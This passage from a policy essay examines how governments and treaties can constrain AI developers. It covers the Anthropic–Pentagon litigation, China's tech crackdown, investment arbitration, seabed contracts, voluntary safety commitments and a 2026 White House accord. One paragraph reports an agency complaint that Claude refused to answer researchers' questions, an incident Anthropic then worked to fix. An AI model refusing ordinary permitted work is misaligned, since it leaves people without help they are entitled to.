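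On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no hearing beforehand. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and his department kept negotiating a contract after the ban, writing that "we are very close here". She said the department could choose its suppliers but could not impose a boycott.

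On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute, which Congress passed in 2018 to keep risky suppliers out of federal purchasing. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the results differ because the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, while the majority in Washington held that the 2018 law does not. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both do. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does.

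By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also relied on an agency's complaint that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. This was apparently the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Judge Lin had discounted because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had promptly worked on a fix.

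Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

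Neither side got what it wanted. The Pentagon never obtained unrestricted use of Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The military also found it hard to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that American forces used it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

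Daugirdas, who wrote before the rulings, cites the designation as proof that the administration will not hand policy over to companies. She is right about the intention, but Washington mostly used its power as a large customer. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the government could have forced a developer to provide a product against its will. An American court protected Anthropic, and the company's control over a scarce technology counted for less because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

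In this dispute, the government also punished a company for keeping a limit, whereas a safety treaty would need governments to enforce limits. The appeals court's reasoning might cause problems for such a treaty later. If a developer's ability to build refusals into a model can count as a security risk, a treaty that required such refusals could bring a home state's safety law into conflict with its purchasing law, and the legislature would have to decide which prevails.

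### China's technology companies in 2021

Beijing met no such resistance from its courts. It had already stopped Ant Group's share listing in late 2020. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, Ant's sister company, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales, for making merchants sell only on its platform. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York at the end of June, the internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022 and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which wrecked an industry that had attracted billions in investment.

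China's campaign against its technology companies is the clearest evidence against the view that such companies have outgrown the state. The companies had hundreds of millions of users and held much of the country's payment and shopping data, but none of them defied an order for long. Daugirdas puts the loss in their market value at a trillion dollars. She quotes the writer Dan Wang, who saw the campaign partly as ordinary regulation and partly as an attempt to break a rival "power center".

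Investment in China's technology sector fell after the government's crackdown on platform companies, and by 2023 officials were promising to support the same companies. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Beijing could probably stop an Alibaba training run tomorrow, but it now wants the company to build strong models. It also cannot recall model weights that a Chinese company has already published.

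### Governments without a frontier developer

Nearly all the other members of the United Nations have no domestic frontier AI developer to command. Many depend on foreign companies for cloud services as well as chatbots. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market. Singh and Reuel cite a figure of 17.7 percent for the technology industry's share of Singapore's national income in 2024, so a hint that large firms might leave could discourage strict rules there. Governments also depend on companies for information about AI models. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training compute and training data, and foreign regulators had no other source for them.

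Disputes over social media give some idea of what such governments can achieve. In August 2024 a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, Elon Musk's platform, because it had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied on both points, paid about $5 million in fines, and returned after 39 days. Canada had less success with a 2023 law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead. Both governments could set terms for what happened on their own territory, and a company will meet such terms if the market is worth more to it than avoiding the precedent. Neither dispute changed what X or Meta did in other countries.

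A foreign company's apparent power sometimes belongs to its home state. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never cut off the court itself. The court later decided to move to open-source office software. In June, users in the United States and abroad lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision by the US government alone.

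In some cases the company decides. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The following year the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave Washington a say in how the service was used that Kyiv had not had.

Some governments are trying to reduce their dependence, usually by changing partners. Germany is preparing an AI system for public services that uses OpenAI's models in the German firm SAP's cloud. France backs its own developer, Mistral, but an Emirati fund is helping to pay for the French data centres. China offers an alternative to American suppliers, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud sites in 37 partner countries. He expects these exports to make buyers more dependent on Beijing.

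### How these governments describe their position

Poorer countries were complaining about foreign companies long before AI. Daugirdas writes that in the 1970s former colonies used the UN General Assembly to try to gain more control over multinational corporations, an effort that had largely failed by the mid-1980s. When international bodies began to admit more private groups, some developing countries objected that this gave organisations from rich countries a stronger voice than their own.

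Recent statements about AI tend to treat companies and great powers as one problem. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between hegemons and giant cloud companies. French President Emmanuel Macron said at a European summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025 that Europe refused to be a "vassal". Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi listed national sovereignty among his five principles for AI at the Delhi summit in February 2026. These leaders also want public money for AI companies at home, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

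China presents itself as the more respectful supplier of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says providers of AI products should "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they serve. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that European law did not apply to it, and nothing public suggests that Beijing corrected the company. When a government promises that its companies will obey foreign law, other countries depend on that government to enforce the promise, because only it can make the companies comply.

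### Unable or unwilling

Suppose 60 states join the example agreement, and only A and B have authority over Company X's managers or chips. Hospitals in State C use X's model to schedule operations. If C threatens to block X over an untested run, X risks losing €1 billion of its €40 billion in yearly sales, while C's hospitals would need months to switch to another supplier. The other 57 states can pass resolutions but can't make X stop. A could order X to stop the same day, but its army also uses X's models, and its ministers want the next one. C would have more leverage if it negotiated before joining. It could ask A to promise access to X's test results and to guarantee that X will keep serving the hospitals during any dispute.

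States differ in how much control they have over AI companies. The United States and China can stop their own developers, and both have imposed heavy costs on leading technology firms within days. If either lets a company break a treaty rule, it is most likely because it does not want to enforce the rule. Other states cannot lawfully stop a training run in another country. They can refuse the product, but they are reluctant to because they depend on it.

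AI companies fund election campaigns, employ most of the experts and supply the army. A home state that is unwilling to regulate them for those reasons has lost some control, even if it keeps its legal powers. The evidence that this has happened is mixed. Lobbying weakened New York's law, but the federal government attacked Anthropic when the company was one of the country's most successful developers. An accident or an election can also quickly end a home state's unwillingness, but neither can give authority to a state that has never had it over a company.

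Home states do lack the ability to know what happens inside a laboratory. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks even inside OpenAI. Home states could also lose leverage. Hegseth could drop Anthropic because other developers were ready to replace it, but a government that came to rely on a single supplier would find that much harder.

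## Ways of binding companies directly

Governments could bypass an unwilling home state with a treaty that gives companies rights and duties directly. International law allows this because states decide whom their treaties cover. States have used this freedom several times, though far more readily to give companies rights than to impose duties on them.

### Suing governments under investment treaties

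More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, most of them between two countries. Each government promises to treat the other country's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Most of these treaties also let an investor take the host government to arbitration directly, whereas Barcelona Traction's shareholders needed a government to bring their claim. Courts in most countries will enforce an award against the losing state's commercial property.

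The cigarette maker Philip Morris used two of these treaties against public health laws. In April 2010 Australia announced that it would ban logos on cigarette packets. The following February, Philip Morris moved the ownership of its Australian business to a company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. That company began arbitration in November 2011, as parliament passed the law. In December 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the claim. They found that Philip Morris had restructured mainly to gain the treaty's protection in a dispute it could already foresee, which was an abuse of rights. Australia spent about A$24 million on its defence and recovered half.

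The case against Uruguay reached a ruling on the merits. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80 percent of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand. Philip Morris's Swiss companies sought about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In July 2016 the arbitrators rejected every claim, because Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect health and had never promised the company that its rules would stay the same. One of the three arbitrators, however, thought the single-version rule was arbitrary. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. A foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg had helped to pay for Uruguay's defence. New Zealand delayed its packaging law for years while it waited to see how Australia fared.

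An AI company could use the same treaties against a host state that seized its model weights or banned its product. Huawei has already brought a claim against Sweden for excluding its equipment from 5G networks. An AI company would have its best case against a government that attracted a data centre with specific promises and then broke them. After the Uruguay award, a state could much more easily defend a safety rule that applied equally to domestic and foreign developers.

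Whether a company can challenge a country's AI rules through investor arbitration depends largely on which treaties the country has signed. The free trade agreement between the United States and Australia leaves out investor arbitration, so OpenAI could not use it to challenge the AI regulator that Australia plans. OpenAI could transfer ownership of its Australian business to a company in a country whose treaty with Australia allows arbitration, but Philip Morris lost its case against Australia because it did this after the dispute was foreseeable. The Medicare breach has probably already made a dispute over AI rules foreseeable.

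Governments can remove this risk when they write a treaty. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which took effect in 2018 without the United States, lets its members refuse investors' claims over tobacco control. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise rule out compensation for any measure that the agreement requires.

Investment treaties put hardly any duties on companies. In 2016, arbitrators in a dispute over a water concession near Buenos Aires agreed to hear Argentina's counterclaim that the Spanish investor Urbaser had violated the human right to water. They rejected it because international law put the duty to provide water on Argentina, while Urbaser's duty came only from its contract.

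### Miners under contract with an international authority

The law of the sea puts duties directly on companies. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, as the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 bars any state or "natural or juridical person," a term that includes companies, from claiming those minerals except under the convention's rules (text as published by La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group).

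A company that wants to explore the international seabed must sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and find a state to sponsor it. Under Annex III of the convention, the sponsor must ensure through its own legal system that the company keeps to its contract. This is a duty of due diligence, and a sponsor that has met it is not liable for damage the company causes. Judges advised in 2011 that poorer states owe the same care as rich ones, since otherwise companies would look for sponsors with weak rules.

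The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can hear contract disputes between the International Seabed Authority and a company. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them. The Authority can also suspend or end the contract of a company that seriously, persistently and wilfully violates its basic terms. The Authority therefore has a direct claim against a mining company, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has to go through a government.

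### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, entered this system through subsidiaries in two Pacific island states. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) obtained exploration contracts in 2011 and 2012, each for about 75,000 square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico. The seabed there holds metal lumps, called nodules, containing copper, nickel and manganese. The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 but has not finished them, so the company could explore without knowing when or on what terms it could mine.

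The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 statute lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up such permits. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and the subsidiary filed a new application the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the new application raised the mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, parts of which overlap areas covered by the international contracts of the subsidiary's sister companies.

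The Authority had no power over NOAA, so it questioned its own contractors. In March 2026 it asked NORI for information about possible breaches of its contract. NORI and TOML responded by suing the Authority in June, in the first contentious cases to reach the Chamber. They asked the judges to suspend the inquiry, arguing that the Authority had not given them a fair hearing.

Both sides got part of what they wanted in July. The Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them, but did not stop the inquiry (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, sees a lasting gain for contractors, who now have a proven way to challenge the Authority's procedure. Days later the Authority extended NORI's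 contract by five years. TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027. The final judgment may decide whether The Metals Company can keep its international contracts while a sister company mines under an American permit. Judge Kriangsak Kittichaisaree suggested that the Chamber could then examine whether the group had misused its companies' legal separation to evade the treaty.

The American application is also still pending. NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify it (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Certification would only begin an environmental review, with another round of public comments (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). In August, The Metals Company still expected its permit before the last quarter of 2027, when it plans to start using its collection equipment (The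 Metals Company, *TMC Provides Second Quarter 2026 Corporate Update*, 2026). Conservation groups are challenging an exploration application that NOAA has already certified, because the agency did not let the public see the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The United States argues that mining the international seabed is a freedom open to every state and that the convention's seabed rules do not bind non-members. Convention members still have some leverage over the project. Under Article 137, they must not recognise rights to minerals mined outside the convention's system, and Allseas, the company building the collection system, is based in Switzerland, a member. Swiss law could therefore obstruct the project even though the Authority cannot.

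Seabed contracts worked while the International Seabed Authority was the only body offering claims that banks and customers would accept. Once the United States offered its own, the company had less reason to obey the Authority. Nobody needs a claim from an international body to train an AI model, so an AI authority would have to control something else developers need. The chip agreement Belfield proposes would give it that control, as long as the chip-making countries stayed in.

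The members of the example agreement could create a licensing body and let chipmakers sell 10,000 advanced chips to Company X only after X signs a contract with that body. In the contract, X would promise an outside test before any run above 10^26 FLOP and accept the jurisdiction of an international tribunal. If X skipped the test in State B, the body could sue X directly, and State C would no longer have to show that A or B broke a promise. The contract would have to cover X's whole corporate group, because otherwise X could move the run to a sister company in State D that hasn't signed. If B closed the data centre, X might claim its €3 billion cost under an investment treaty between A and B, unless the example agreement ruled out such claims.

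### The UN and human rights duties

The United Nations began to draft a code of conduct for multinational companies in the 1970s, after reports that the American telephone company ITT had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Developing countries wanted the code to impose duties on companies. Richer countries wanted it to protect companies from host governments too, and the two groups never agreed on whether it should be binding. The UN gave up in 1992. Meanwhile, the number of investment treaties between two countries rose from 385 at the end of 1989 to 1,857 ten years later.

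In 2003 a UN expert body approved norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. The Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, responded that the text had no legal standing. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, to work out what to do next, and he gave up on binding duties. His Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, rest on the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. Under the principles, companies should look for harm in their own operations and supply chains, prevent it and report on what they did.

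The principles are not binding, but legislators have used them as a model. France required large companies to publish and carry out such plans in 2017, and Germany followed with a supply chain law in 2021. The EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, then agreed in late 2025 to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The directive would still cover Google and Meta, but probably not a developer with a few thousand staff, however powerful its models.

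Ecuador and South Africa reopened the question of a treaty in June 2014, when the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the EU's members on the Council voted against. By the end of the eleventh yearly session, in October 2025, negotiators had produced several drafts but no agreed text. Even those drafts would mostly require states to make companies liable under national law. Governments have failed for fifty years to agree on direct duties concerning forced labour or river pollution, so they are unlikely to agree quickly on direct duties for AI developers.

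### What AI companies have promised and taken back

Companies can make commitments without a treaty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state which risks it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below the intolerable level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

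About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by spring 2025, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the frameworks varied widely. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and released it in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No company faced a penalty, because nobody had been appointed to judge compliance under the text.

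Anthropic had voluntarily made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell short of what a more capable model required. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Sofi, it was replaced by public goals that Anthropic itself calls non-binding, regular risk reports, and outside review in high-risk cases. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, replied that by this logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seemed to lag behind.

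Kaplan's explanation is plausible, since a developer that pauses alone loses customers while its rivals continue. But it means that a company is likely to drop a safety promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic also signed the Seoul text, which contains a very similar promise, and no government or customer could sue the company over the change.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems can see far more than those who receive a finished model for a week. But a company that invites evaluators in can also remove them, unless a contract or law prevents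 it.

Competition law makes it harder for companies to make joint promises, because rivals that agree to slow down may be restricting the market illegally. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly agreeing to "pace" development. Only governments can solve this problem. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the US president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

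### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The accord sets out four layers of controls, and the National Law Review lists much of what it omits.

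| Layer | What each company should do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways | The technical standard the controls must meet |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | The consequence if managers ignore the team |
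| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The auditor's qualifications, methods and independence, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not require a company to stop training a model that fails an audit. Other governments are not parties to it, so they have no right to the audit reports and no say if a company ignores them.

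The signatories agreed to dates later, when they met officials on 3 December, according to the White House account reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee. These dates are more useful than the accord itself because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor.

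The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and negotiates security agreements that, by law, must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official compares the pact with these agreements. The pact says "we believe each company should", and the former official says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company broke a commitment worded that way. The pact uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

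T-Mobile signed a CFIUS agreement in 2018 to get approval for its merger with Sprint. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty because T-Mobile had failed to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to data. The company had accepted the agreement's terms because the president could have blocked the merger. The six AI companies needed no such approval in September, which probably explains the mild wording better than careless drafting does.

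The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord. It argues that a voluntary standard can adapt as the technology changes, and that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the problems of government licensing. It also considers the accord partly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks its public promises. Its main worries are that a new developer may never sign, and that nobody has defined which penalties the government may use, so officials might choose anything from a lawsuit to an export ban like the one on Anthropic's models.

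The former official is more convincing than Cato about the wording of the companies' commitments. Cato calls them "explicit and clear", but the FTC could hardly prove that a company broke a promise if it said only what companies should do. Cato's worry about unlimited government discretion also supports CFIUS-style terms, which tell a company in advance what it must do.

### How a promise gains legal force

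American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers. The FTC would have to show that a company made a misleading claim that mattered to its customers' decisions. It could easily show this if a signatory falsely told hospitals that an independent auditor had approved its controls. Even then, the first case usually ends with an order governing the company's future conduct rather than a fine. In 2012 Facebook accepted a 20-year order, without a fine, to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

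The Commission must also be willing to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, so the government may prefer to keep the companies cooperative.

Other countries can enforce promises against companies that sell to their residents. Under an EU directive, it is misleading for a company to advertise that it is bound by a code of conduct and then break a commitment in the code, but only if that commitment is firm and verifiable. European authorities could therefore act on a promise that a company made in Washington, without an American agency's help. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date might be firm and verifiable enough, but a statement that begins "We believe each company should" probably would not be.

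Contracts are more precise. A bank that buys an AI service can require an annual safety audit and the right to cancel if the developer fails it. But only the bank can enforce that term, and the bank may waive it for a discount. Governments are bigger customers and can add penalties. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold American agencies systems with security flaws while stating that they met the required standards. Procurement can also weaken safety promises. The Pentagon, for example, punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on the use of Claude.

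An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that has not been audited, or charge it more, and can cancel the policy if the developer lied. This has worked for ordinary risks, such as fires, because insurers have long records of past losses. They have hardly any such records for advanced AI, and in 2025 some began asking American regulators to let them exclude it from standard business policies. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may also go without insurance. No insurer could pay for the worst accidents, so premiums would not reflect the risk of them.

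Legislation can make all of these promises compulsory. The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring finds many of the same ideas, including independent evaluation, in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. California already bars large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. That law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

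Only a statute can bind a developer that has made no commitments. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, with a classified test of their hacking abilities. Just Security considers the tests worthwhile but thinks the order's main flaw is that companies can decline to take part, since a safety regime exists to bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".
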